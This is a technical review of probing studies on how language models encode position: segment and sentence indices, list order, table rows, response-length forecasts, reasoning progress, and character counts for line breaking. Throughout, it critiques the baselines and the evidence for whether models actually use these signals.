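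### Sentence clusters in the positional stream

Lequeu and colleagues have other evidence that their separate-stream model represents sentences. They plotted the position vectors of the tokens in one long document along their two main components, which account for about 90% of the variance. Tokens from the same sentence lie close together, and the gaps between sentences widen from layer to layer. In the last layer, the position term of the attention scores also divides an example text into blocks that follow its sentences and paragraphs.

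Some of the clustering is trivial, because tokens in the same sentence have neighbouring positions and would sit close together on any smooth curve that encodes position. The gaps between sentences are the meaningful result, because token index alone would not explain a larger step at a full stop than elsewhere.

Gaps between clusters still don't show that the model counts sentences. If the model moved every token's position vector to the centre of its sentence, the plot would show perfectly separate clusters, but each cluster's location would encode the sentence's position in tokens, not the number of sentences before it. For the sentence lengths assumed above, this grouping would also lower the R² for global position by only about 0.004. The probe scores and the plots therefore describe different scales, and neither confirms the other. If the deeper layers did count sentences better, the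 position vector's segment score should rise relative to its position score, but the ratio stays at 95% or 96% from layer 0 to layer 4.

The more convincing evidence comes from a change to the architecture. The standard model mixes the two vectors in its feed-forward part, so a full stop's identity can alter its position vector. Lequeu and colleagues trained another copy with a separate feed-forward network for each vector. This copy did not develop the sentence clusters or the block-shaped attention, even though the two vectors still shared attention weights.

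This makes sense, because the lookup table supplies the same position vectors for every document, so information about where sentences end has to come from the words. The result suggests that the clusters reflect the text and that shared attention weights are not enough to produce them. Lequeu and colleagues describe the outcome but give no probe scores for the copy. A segment probe on both position streams, with global position in the baseline, would quantify the comparison. If the clusters encode a sentence count, partial R² should be above zero in the standard model and close to zero in the copy.

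Lequeu and colleagues also ran Flash-Holmes, a set of probing tasks on linguistic phenomena. The separate-stream model scored 0.89 on sentence order, compared with 0.65 for the RoPE model whose width matches its meaning vector. They suggest that gains like this come from the structure the separate-stream model preserves, but this gain may also come from plain global position, which the model keeps and RoPE does not. On next-sentence prediction, the separate-stream model scored 0.43, slightly below the others. The published scores for the added-vector and relative-bias models are identical on every phenomenon, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models, so one set is probably a copying error.

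### Counting words at a fixed position

A cleaner experiment needs texts in which the same token position can have different indices. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* (Nanda, 2023) did this for words by varying their length in tokens. Each prompt had the same prefix of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random lowercase English words. Each word had one, two or three tokens with equal probability, so the third word could end anywhere from three to nine tokens after the prefix. Nanda ran the prompts through GPT-2 Small and trained a logistic regression on the layer 3 hidden state of each word's last token to predict the word's index. The training and validation prompts used different parts of the dictionary, so the probe could not rely on memorizing individual words.

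Nanda then plotted the probe's predictions separately for each position. At a given position, the predictions leaned strongly towards the correct word, which position alone can't explain. The effect was clear for the first few words and messy for the later ones.

Nanda spent only an afternoon on this and did not record the probe's accuracy. It would have been hard to interpret anyway, because Nanda did not balance positions across the seven classes. With these word lengths, the best possible guess from position alone is right 55% of the time, against 14% for chance. The meaningful evidence is therefore the comparison at equal positions.

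Nanda points out a second cue that this doesn't rule out. In GPT-2's tokenizer, the first token of a word usually includes the space before it. If the last token of a word begins with a space, the word has only one token, and at a given position, shorter words mean a higher word index. The best possible accuracy is 55% using position alone and 61% using both cues. A single accuracy figure above 61% would have ruled out the two cues together as a full explanation.

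Nanda also suggests how a model might count words. An attention head gives a high score to the last full stop or newline and a lower score to every token that begins with a space. With the scores of 3 and 1 that Nanda uses as an example, and all other tokens ignored, the share of attention on words after $n$ of them is

$$\frac{n e^{1}}{e^{3} + n e^{1}} = \frac{n}{e^{2} + n}$$

This share rises from 0.12 to 0.21 between the first word and the second, but only from 0.45 to 0.49 between the sixth and the seventh. That would explain why the probe got worse along the row. It also led Nanda to predict that models represent a word's position as something like "third word of the fifth sentence" rather than "word 98".

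The same arithmetic would also apply if a head with an unrelated purpose happens to spread a little attention over all recent tokens, as one might. The probe could then estimate the word index from the amount of "begins with a space" in the head's output. Nanda doubts this explanation because the probe also identifies the middle words, not just the first and last. But a logistic regression with seven classes can divide a single number into seven ordered ranges, so the probe's success on middle words doesn't rule the explanation out. Nanda did not test whether GPT-2 uses the directions the probe found, and looked at only one layer and one prefix.

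### Order in a list and rows in a table

List items are also segments, and language models often have to keep them apart. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used texts that list the contents of seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ..."), followed by a question about one of the boxes. They looked for the main directions of variation in the hidden state of the box's letter in the question. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one of these directions tracked the box's place in the list.

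In such a list, the third box also appears at a later token than the second, so the direction might encode token position instead of the box's place in the order. Dai and colleagues wrote new texts to separate position from order. In some, they repeated a fixed statement, such as "the PC is in Box Z", before the box of interest. More repetitions move that box to a later token without changing its place in the order, because the repeated box counts only once. This let them compare boxes at the same token position but at different places in the order. In other texts, they added filler words at the start, which is a weaker control because it moves every box by the same amount. They conclude that the direction primarily encodes order.

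Changing the hidden state along this direction also changed the answer. In one example, one step made Llama2-7B answer that Box Z contains the stone, and two steps gave the map. The steps were not exact, since three steps gave the map again instead of the fourth item, the coat. Even so, the model clearly uses this direction to find its answer. None of the segment probes on ordinary documents has shown that the model uses the direction the probe finds.

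*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same kind of text, with 20 boxes, to compare ways of supplying position. Its three decoders have 665 million parameters each. One applies RoPE in every layer and lets every token attend to all earlier ones. In the second, half of the layers have a window of 128 tokens. The third has the same windows but no positional encoding in the layers without a window. A logistic regression on the hidden state of each box's letter, halfway through the network, predicted either the item's place in the list or the object in the box:

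| Decoder | Place in list, 16K training | Object, 16K training | Place in list, 32K training | Object, 32K training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE everywhere | 94.8% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Windows in half the layers | 91.6% | 98.8% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Windows, RoPE only inside them | 82.7% | 99.4% | 83.9% | 99.5% |

Here 16K and 32K are the training context lengths. The object probe is a control for content. Objects appear in random order, so an object's identity gives no information about its place in the list. The probe's high scores show that the third decoder's loss is specific to order rather than a general decline in its representations.

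However, the control does not separate list order from token position. All 20 items have the same wording, so if every object and letter is one token, each item starts at the same position in every prompt. Token position would predict an item's place in the list with 100% accuracy, and *Shifting Mechanisms* describes no control for this. The drop from 94.8% to 82.7% could be a loss of list order, token position, or both. Adding filler of random length between the items would separate the two.

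The study also copied hidden states between prompts to test how the decoders pick answers. The prompts differed so that the answer showed whether the model had used place in the list or content. The share of answers based on place was 17.6% in the first decoder and 10.0% in the third, in line with their probe scores. But it was 19.4% in the second, whose probe score was about three points below the first's, so a more readable index did not always mean that the model relied on it more.

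In Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, the segments are the rows of a table. They generated 2,000 tables in Markdown, a plain-text format that puts each row on its own line and separates cells with a vertical bar, and probed three current decoders for the row and column of a token. The best layers gave these accuracies:

| Target | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
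|---|---|---|---|
| Row, 15 classes | 74.6% | 82.1% | 80.3% |
| Column, 9 classes | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.2% |

The row number is a segment index because it rises at every newline and never resets, while the column number restarts on each line. The gap in probe performance between them fits Nanda's guess that models count better over short stretches from a nearby anchor. Bassi and Tomar suggest instead that a token's identity reveals its column. But the vertical bar is the same in every column, so this could hold only if cell contents differ by column. Part of the gap could also come from the larger number of row classes.

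The row probes probably understate what the models encode, because Bassi and Tomar fitted them on 4,000 tokens with more than 2,000 dimensions. Part of the probes' success may also come from position, since later rows come later in the text, and the paper reports no position-only baseline. Using tables of different widths would weaken the link between row and position by putting the same row at different positions, as different sentence lengths do for sentences.

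Bassi and Tomar also identified the three directions along which the average hidden states of different rows vary most, and replaced a token's values along them with those of a token from another row. The probe's accuracy fell sharply, while doing the same along three random directions usually changed it by less than one point. The row information is therefore concentrated in a few directions. Bassi and Tomar did not check whether the replacement affected the models' output, so the test does not show whether the models use this information.

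### Models with a paragraph coordinate

A different approach is to give the model the segment index and study how the model uses it. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026) describes decoders in which RoPE's rotations encode the paragraph number, the sentence number within the paragraph, and the token number within the sentence, instead of a single position. The experimenter can change a token's paragraph number without changing the words or their order. The models are small, with eight layers and 512 dimensions, and each was trained for 5,000 steps on encyclopedia articles (WikiText-2), web pages (OpenWebText) or Python code.

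Inserting a false paragraph boundary changed attention across it by about as much as a real boundary did. On a scale where 0 is the usual level within a paragraph and 1 is the level across a real boundary, false boundaries scored between 1.06 and 1.52. The content of the coordinate also affected the models' loss on new text. On WikiText-2, the loss was 5.41 with the true paragraph numbers, 5.48 with a number that rose at regular intervals, 5.56 with random boundaries, and 5.76 with the same number throughout.

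A model may respond to any extra coordinate, even one unrelated to paragraphs. The study therefore includes control models that received random boundaries, which were as frequent as the real ones but redrawn at every training step. The first two columns of results below show how much lower the logarithm of attention was between tokens in different paragraphs than between tokens equally far apart in the same paragraph. The other three give the balanced accuracy of a last-layer linear probe that predicts whether a token is in the same paragraph as the one before it. Chance is 0.5, and "ordinary" refers to a decoder with standard RoPE.

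| Text | Attention, true numbers | Attention, random numbers | Probe, ordinary | Probe, random numbers | Probe, true numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | −0.77 | −0.24 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| WikiText-2 | −0.48 | −0.22 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| OpenWebText | −0.31 | −0.33 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

A value of −0.77 means that attention fell to a little less than half. Random numbers also lowered attention, so a drop at a boundary is not alone evidence of paragraph structure. True numbers lowered it further in code and WikiText-2, but the difference was not detectable on web pages. The probe's advantage for true over random numbers was consistent across training runs only in code.

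The high probe scores with random numbers are puzzling, since random boundaries carry no information about where the real paragraphs begin. The paper doesn't specify the probe's target for those models, but it may have been the random boundary. If so, the score shows only that a model's hidden states reflect a number it was given.

None of this shows that an ordinary decoder works out paragraph numbers by itself. Probes on the ordinary models scored only 0.61 to 0.68, which is low for a yes-or-no question about a boundary one token back. The inputs probably contained no blank-line tokens, because a token directly after one would be easy to recognize and the scores would have been higher. A model has to detect boundaries before it can count them, so these small decoders are unlikely to have an accurate paragraph index, at least when the text doesn't mark its paragraphs. The lack of paragraph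 numbers didn't hurt their predictions. Their loss on WikiText-2 was 5.38, against 5.41 for the models that received the true numbers, and the losses on code were practically equal.

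## Position within a sentence and distance to the end of a response

Global position and segment index both rise from the start of a document to its end. A probe can instead predict a measure of position that restarts in every segment, such as the local offset, segment progress, or the number of tokens left.

The text read so far determines only the offset. An encoder can compute the other two from the rest of the sentence, but a decoder has to predict them.

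### The limit on a decoder's forecast

If many continuations are plausible, even the best forecast will often be wrong. The highest R² that any probe on a decoder could reach for a target $y$ is

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid \text{text so far})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

where the numerator is the average variance of $y$ among the possible continuations of the same text.

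This limit can differ a lot between tokens left and progress. Suppose that every token has the same small chance of ending its sentence, whatever came before. For a randomly chosen token, the offset $a$ (the number of tokens before it) is then independent of the number $r$ after it, so a hidden state that contains only the offset has an R² of 0 for tokens left. The offset does help predict progress, $a/(a+r)$, because a token with a large offset is probably well into its sentence. When sentences are long on average, the best linear prediction of progress from the offset has an R² of 1/3, and the best nonlinear one has an R² of $4\pi^2 - 39$, or about 0.48.

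A probe can therefore predict progress fairly well even if the decoder's hidden states don't encode where the sentence will end. If sentence lengths vary less than in this example, the offset predicts progress better. A progress probe on a decoder needs the offset as a baseline, just as a segment-index probe needs global position.

### Segment progress in four encoders

Lequeu and colleagues fitted a progress probe to the same four encoders and documents as in their other two experiments. The R² scores on held-out documents were:

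| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Relative biases | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Added position vectors | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Separate streams, both vectors | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | – |
| Separate streams, position vector only | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |
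| Separate streams, meaning vector only | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

All four models score between 0.67 and 0.80 for progress in layers 1 to 3, including the RoPE model, which never got above 0.32 for global position. In the separate-stream model, the position vector scores near zero for progress, though it scored at least 0.85 for segment index. The meaning vector alone does as well as both vectors together. Lequeu and colleagues call the four models' good scores unexpected and conclude that progress comes entirely from the meaning vector.

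The position vector fails because progress through a sentence resets at different places in each document. In a document of 26 sentences, progress climbs from 0 to 1 and drops back 26 times, so global position is useless for predicting it, except near the start of the text. The sentence clusters described earlier would not help either, because moving a sentence's tokens closer together weakens the differences between its beginning and its end.

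Progress also drops less than global position in the last layer. In the model with added position vectors, progress falls from 0.66 to 0.46, while global position falls from 0.82 to 0.24. This may be because progress helps the model fill in masked words, which would make training less likely to remove it. For example, a word just before a full stop is more likely to be a noun than to be "the".

Progress values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. An R² of 0.76 therefore means a typical error of $0.29 \times \sqrt{0.24}$, or about 0.14 of a sentence, which is almost three tokens in a 20-token sentence. Predicting 0.25 for every token in the first half of a sentence and 0.75 for every token in the second half would do about as well, with an R² of 0.75.

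(Segments of a single token have no defined progress, because the formula divides by the length minus one. Runs of punctuation such as "?!" produce such segments under a rule that starts a new one at every terminal mark, and the paper doesn't specify how it treats them.)

### Recognizing the ends of a sentence

Since the meaning vector carries the signal, the probe may depend on particular words and punctuation marks. Consider a predictor that recognizes only the first and last tokens of each sentence. It predicts 0 for the first, 1 for the last and 0.5 for everything in between. For a sentence of $L$ tokens,

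$$R^2 = \frac{6(L-1)}{L(L+1)}$$

With $L = 20$, this is 0.27, close to the 0.29 of the RoPE model in layer 0. Recognizing a few more tokens at each end raises the score quickly:

| Tokens recognized at each end of a 20-token sentence | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.79 |

A model could therefore reach the best published scores by marking the four tokens on either side of a boundary, without any information about the twelve tokens in the middle. The RoPE model's rise in R² from 0.29 at layer 0 to 0.70 at layer 1 is consistent with a signal that spreads outwards from punctuation, but equally consistent with a rough estimate of progress for every token. A single R² cannot distinguish the two. Plotting the average prediction for each true offset, separately by sentence length, would show whether the predictions are flat in the middle.

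The last token of a sentence is easier to recognize than the first, because it is usually a full stop. Recognizing only the last token gives an R² of $3/(L+1)$, or 0.14 in a 20-token sentence. The first token is harder partly because the encoders' tokenizer removes capital letters. To recognize it, a model has to attend to the previous token and find a full stop there. The model with added position vectors has an R² of only 0.20 in layer 0, so it apparently hasn't finished identifying first tokens by then.

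Three baselines would show how much of the score comes from such cues, and Lequeu and colleagues report none of them:

- **Token identity.** This is the static-vector baseline described earlier, with vectors for the current token and a few neighbours.
- **No punctuation.** The researcher deletes full stops and line breaks from the input but keeps the original boundaries for the labels. A high score would then mean that the model infers boundaries from grammar and meaning.
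- **Shuffled words.** Shuffling the words inside each sentence while leaving the full stop in place preserves every token's distance from the boundaries but destroys the grammar. If the score hardly changed, the model would have to be tracking distance. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because these encoders never trained on scrambled text.

A cheaper check is to leave the first and last few tokens of each sentence out of the score.

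### Word position within a sentence in GPT-2

The offset is the fairest target for a decoder because it requires no forecasting. *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, a 2024 student project by Baldwin and Newkirk at Northwestern University, provides some evidence on it. They repeated Nanda's experiment on random words and then extended it to natural sentences.

A linear classifier on layer 3 identified a word's place among ten random common words, which followed a fixed prefix, with 75% accuracy. It was nearly perfect for the first word and poor for the ninth, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.48. The students acknowledge that token position is a strong clue here, because common words are usually one token long.

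For natural text, the probe predicted which bin a word's position in the sentence fell into, with each bin holding about the same number of tokens. With ten bins, accuracy was 63% on the Brown corpus, a collection of varied American prose, and 45% on presidential speeches. In one example text, the signal for "start of sentence" rose after real sentence endings but not at the full stops in "George R. R. Martin", so the probe was not simply detecting full stops in that case.

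Their only baseline for these scores is an untrained network, which scored about 10%, the same as chance. This is weak evidence, because a linear probe should recover some information about position even from GPT-2's random position vectors. If word position correlated with token position in their data, as their plot for the Brown corpus suggests, chance accuracy may mean that their untuned training settings did not suit the untrained model. A baseline that used token position and the identity of recent tokens would have been more useful. They mention removing punctuation as future work.

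### Predicting the length of a response from the prompt

Most research on forecasting concerns whole responses rather than sentences. *How Much is Left?* describes two linear probes for response length. One predicts the total number of tokens from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and the other predicts the number of remaining tokens from the hidden state at each response token. The study covers three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets. Five of the datasets contain ordinary questions. In the other two, the model counts up to or down from a given number, so the prompt fixes the length.

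The scores are mean absolute errors in tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B they were:

| Dataset | Total length: median | Total length: probe | Tokens left: median | Tokens left: countdown | Tokens left: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 150.2 | 29.7 | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 150.2 | 5.3 | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 58.7 | 42.3 | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 166.3 | 115.3 | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
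| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 204.2 | 117.2 | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 212.2 | 141.7 | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.9 | 44.2 | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The median baseline always predicts the median of the test data. The countdown starts from the prompt-end probe's estimate and subtracts one for every token written.

The probe beat the median at the end of the prompt in every combination of model and dataset the study tested. On GSM8K, a ridge regression on the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5, so these surface features account for half of the probe's improvement over the median. The rest could still reflect properties of the question that word counts miss, such as how many steps the problem needs.

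Any forecast made at this point has limited accuracy because the models generate each token partly at random, so answers to the same question vary in length. Across ten answers to each GSM8K question, one answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens is fairly close to this. The probe reduces the error by 69% of the gap between the median baseline and the 34.8-token figure, while the surface features reduce it by 34% of that gap.

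The probe has many weights because its input concatenates the hidden states of all layers, about 135,000 numbers for Llama. On GSM8K, that is about 18 weights for every training question. Memorizing the training questions would not raise the held-out scores, but the training procedure also used the test error to adjust the learning rate, which may have improved those scores slightly.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, found similar signals at the end of the prompt. They predicted response length with small nonlinear probes, which worked best in the middle layers. The predictions still correlated well with the true lengths on a different set of prompts. The models' own stated estimates of length were poor, and for models without instruction tuning, the rank correlation between stated and actual length was close to zero. Because the probes had a hidden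 layer, their scores don't show that length is linearly readable.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, used a linear probe on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. From the hidden state just before the first reasoning token, the probe predicted the number of reasoning tokens on the MATH dataset with a correlation of 0.84, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.71.

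Harder problems get longer reasoning, so this probe may be predicting difficulty. An obvious baseline would be a regression on MATH's five difficulty levels alone, but Sheng and colleagues do not report one. They used the levels to build a steering vector, the average difference between the hidden states of harder problems and those of the easiest ones. Subtracting a fifth of this vector at every layer cut one 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning on hard science questions from 5,881 tokens to 266, and its accuracy from 56% to 17%. Adding it lengthened the reasoning to 7,274 tokens. But in a 14-billion-parameter model, both changes shortened the reasoning. The vector works mainly by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Since it comes from difficulty labels, its effect doesn't establish that the model has a separate estimate of length.

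### Tokens left during a response

Once the response has started, a probe can use what the model has written so far. In *How Much is Left?*, the probe at each token beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 combinations, came within one token of it in 2, and lost to it by more than one token in 5.

The later hidden states may still contain new information even if the probe predicts less accurately than the countdown, because the countdown is given the exact number of tokens written so far, while the probe has to recover that number from the hidden state. A better test gives the probe the countdown's estimate as an extra input, for the same reason that the regression for segment index should include global position.

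The study also trained control probes on shuffled targets, using Llama and GSM8K. The error was 66.5 tokens when targets were shuffled across responses and 67.6 when they were shuffled within each response, compared with 34.5 for the real probe from the same run. The large gap between the real probe and the within-response control means that the real probe follows progress through a response.

A probe that used only token position and a typical response length would also beat both controls. The study doesn't include this baseline, but the baseline's error is easy to estimate. A countdown from the median length is wrong by the same amount at every token until it reaches zero, and on GSM8K the median differs from the total length by 58.7 tokens on average. The baseline's error should therefore be around 60 tokens, well above the probe's, so Llama's hidden states must contain information about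 the length of the particular response.

These results cover only responses that ended within 1,024 tokens, because the true length of longer ones was unknown. For Llama, this limit excluded less than 1% of GSM8K responses but 31% to 38% of those on OpenThoughts, the dataset where long forecasts matter most.

### Transfer between datasets

A probe that has learned only the typical lengths of its training data should fail on a dataset with different lengths. *How Much is Left?* tests each probe on the other datasets and counts a success when its error is lower than that of always predicting the new dataset's median. Probes trained on ordinary questions succeeded in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on the counting tasks succeeded in 2 of 28, both times on the other counting task.

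The study suggests that a probe trained on the counting tasks can use any direction that correlates with the number in the prompt, even one unrelated to length in other tasks. Ordinary questions have no such single cue, so a probe trained on them has to rely on something more general.

Comparing a probe's error with that of a median baseline is a strict test, because a probe can track length well and still have a high error if its average prediction is wrong. A probe trained on OpenThoughts had an error of 107.9 tokens on GSM8K, against 70.2 for always predicting the median length. The probe may have overestimated every length by a similar amount, which a constant offset would correct. Reporting the correlation as well would help distinguish a probe that fails to track length from one whose average prediction is wrong.

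### The jump at "Wait"

The number of tokens left in a response falls by one at every step, but a probe's estimate of that number can rise if more work turns out to be needed. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before correcting a mistake. In 1,287 GSM8K responses from Qwen3-4B, this token occurred 55 times, and the probe's estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at those points. At comparable places in other responses, the estimate fell by 0.7 tokens.

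In one response, the estimate fell below 10 as the model finished stating an answer, although about 800 tokens remained. It rose back to 71 just before "Wait" and then jumped to 277. This example was chosen for illustration from responses with large errors. All 55 events also came from the half of the responses on which the probe was least accurate.

The simplest explanation is that the probe has learned to add a constant at the word "Wait", which tends to precede long continuations. The probe can do this easily because its input includes the embedding layer, which encodes the current token's identity. The study matched the comparison tokens by position and by the probe's accuracy, but not by identity, and it acknowledges that this leaves the explanation open. One test would be to check whether, among "Wait" tokens alone, larger jumps come before longer continuations. If the probe only adds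 a constant for the word, the jump would be the same whether 50 or 500 tokens followed.

### Steering response length

The study tested whether the probe's direction can affect response length by adding it to Llama's hidden states while the model answered GSM8K questions. At layer 24, pushing the states one way along this direction multiplied response length by 0.65, and pushing them equally far the other way multiplied it by 1.21, with a steady change in between. The average length fell from 227 tokens to 155 in the first case and rose to 283 in the second.

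At layers 8 and 16 the effect was erratic. A small push towards longer responses made them shorter at layer 8, but at layer 16 it made 67% of them reach the 1,024-token limit. Layer 24 and the range of pushes were chosen after these results were known. The study did not include random directions of the same size for comparison, so the effect may not be specific to the direction the probe found. Large disturbances can change the length of a response by making the text worse, and the study did not measure whether the steered answers were correct.

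### Progress through a reasoning trace

Progress through a chain of thought is like segment progress, but measured over a whole response. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, labelled each token of a reasoning trace with its position divided by the trace's length. They fitted a linear regression to the last layer of two distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They kept all the traces for a problem together in either the training set or the test set, but each dataset had 30 problems, so the test set had only about six problems.

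The predictions followed true progress, and a two-layer network did no better than the linear probe. A recurrent network that read the whole sequence of hidden states did better, but it can count the tokens it has read, so its better result doesn't show that the linear probe missed information in the individual states.

Predicted progress dropped when the model started re-solving a problem by another method. On average across the data, it also fell at "again", "hmm" and "wait", and rose at "right", "so" and "okay". These shifts resemble the jump in tokens left and have the same two explanations. Eisenstadt and colleagues don't report a position-only baseline either. Under the constant-chance model from the start of this section, the token count alone could give an R² of 0.48.

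Eisenstadt and colleagues also steered the models by adding the probe's weight vector to the last hidden state. With a 512-token limit, this raised the larger model's correct answers on 420 competition problems from 36 to 100. With a 2,048-token limit, it raised them only from 278 to 284. The method is useful for saving tokens, but it is poor evidence of an internal progress tracker. No later layer receives the altered state, and apart from normalization, adding a fixed vector there only adds a fixed amount to each word's score. The vector could work by making "wait" less likely and the end of the reasoning more likely at every step. They did not compare it with random vectors.

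In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained linear classifiers on traces for about 25,000 maths problems to predict which tenth of the trace a token belongs to. Accuracy was between 27% and 36%, compared with 10% for chance, and was highest in the middle layers. It fell to between 13% and 25% on traces of more than 16,000 tokens, which they had kept out of training.

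They then compared these probes with a simple rule that divides a token's position by the average trace length for the same model and dataset. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probes were off by 15.7 to 17.7 percentage points on traces of up to 16,000 tokens. The rule was off by 18.5, and always guessing the middle would be off by about 25. On longer traces, the probes were off by 32 to 42 points and the rule by 31.7. The rule had an unfair advantage because its averages came from the same traces it was tested on. Even so, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from token position and expected length.

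To measure how much of the error is unavoidable, they had each model continue 3,000 partial traces eight times each and computed the progress that each continuation implied. These values differed from their average by 5.9 percentage points for DeepScaleR and by 2.7 for Qwen3-4B, the largest of their three models. The partial traces came from only one of the benchmarks, but 5.9 points is far below the probes' 15.7, so chance in how the trace continues doesn't explain most of the probes' error. Either the hidden states don't contain a more accurate forecast, or a linear probe can't extract it.

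## Characters since the last line break

Most of the probes described so far show that a position can be read from a model's hidden states, but not whether the model uses it. Line breaking in fixed-width text is an exception. Researchers have probed for the number of characters since the last line break, identified the attention heads that compute it, and traced its effect on the model's output.

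### The line-breaking task

Many emails, court rulings and source files limit the width of their lines. To continue such a text correctly, a model has to predict a newline when the next word will not fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example with a limit of 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding " aluminum." would take ten more, so the line has to break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

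A language model receives text as a list of token numbers, which do not encode the length of each token. To decide where to break a line, it has to count the characters on the current line, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They removed all newlines from varied prose and put them back at the last word boundary within $k$ characters, for $k$ from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability at every width.

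Using many line widths separates the character count from the number of characters remaining. A token 40 characters into its line may be at the edge or have 110 characters to go. With a single width, the two numbers always have the same sum, so a probe for one would also work for the other.

### A high linear score

A linear probe on Haiku's hidden states after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model represents the count along a single line.

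If every width contributes the same amount of text, the count has a standard deviation of about 33 characters, and this R² corresponds to a typical error of about 4 characters. Part of that precision could come from counting tokens. If token lengths are independent with standard deviation $s$, the number of characters in $n$ tokens has variance $ns^2$. Tokens in this data average about 4.5 characters, and $s = 2.5$ is plausible. The average count is about 41 characters, or nine tokens, so the token count alone would leave a variance of about 57 out of a total of 1,110, which gives an R² of 0.95.

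The probe explains about 70% of the variance that this baseline leaves unexplained, so the hidden states seem to reflect the lengths of individual tokens as well as their number. The 70% estimate depends on $s$, and Gurnee and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

### How a linear probe can read a curve

Suppose a model places the counts from 0 to 150 at equal steps along a half-circle, so that a count $c$ has the coordinates

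$$h(c) = \left(\cos\frac{\pi c}{150},\ \sin\frac{\pi c}{150}\right)$$

The first coordinate falls steadily from 1 to −1 as the count rises. A linear probe using only this coordinate can reach an R² of 0.986, with a typical error of 5 characters, even though no two stretches of the code run in the same direction. An R² of 0.985 could therefore come from a strongly curved code without noise or from a straight one with a little noise.

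Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives a more general account. Write the average hidden state at count $c$, after subtracting the overall mean, as

$$\phi(c) = u_1 f_1(c) + u_2 f_2(c) + \dots + u_d f_d(c)$$

where the $u_k$ are fixed directions and the $f_k$ are functions of the count. A linear probe can read any weighted sum of these functions, up to a constant. A high R² for the count shows only that one such sum comes close to a straight line. On a curve that bends through several dimensions, other sums may pick out a narrow range of counts, which would be impossible if the code were a single straight axis.

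Modell's method searches for all the functions that a linear probe can read well, instead of fixing the target in advance. It was applied to the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2-7B, and found the year itself and functions that roughly separate the decades.

Another check reverses the regression and predicts the hidden states from the quantity. On the half-circle, the count explains 83% of the variance of the two coordinates, compared with 100% for a straight line. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tried this check on a simulation with two hidden variables. Ordinary probes scored close to 1 on both a wide random network and a trained one. In reverse, the R² was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. In a language model, the reverse score would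 be low for almost any single quantity, because the hidden state also encodes the text. Computing the score on the average hidden state at each count is more informative.

### Testing outside the training range

A straight code and a curved one differ most when the probe has to predict counts beyond those it was fitted on. On a straight line, the fitted direction stays correct at higher counts. On the half-circle, it does not. A least-squares probe fitted to counts up to 75 gives these predictions:

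| True count | Predicted count | In the training range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | Yes |
| 50 | 51 | Yes |
| 75 | 73 | Yes |
| 100 | 87 | No |
| 125 | 87 | No |
| 150 | 73 | No |

Up to 75 characters, the R² is 0.999 and the typical error is 0.6 characters. Above 75, the typical error is 37 characters, and the predictions eventually fall as the count rises.

R² can hide this failure. The probe still has an R² of 0.78 on the higher counts when the baseline is the training mean of 37.5, because always guessing 37.5 would be even worse. Its R² falls to −1.9 when the baseline is the mean of the higher counts. A plot of predicted against true counts shows the failure more clearly than either number.

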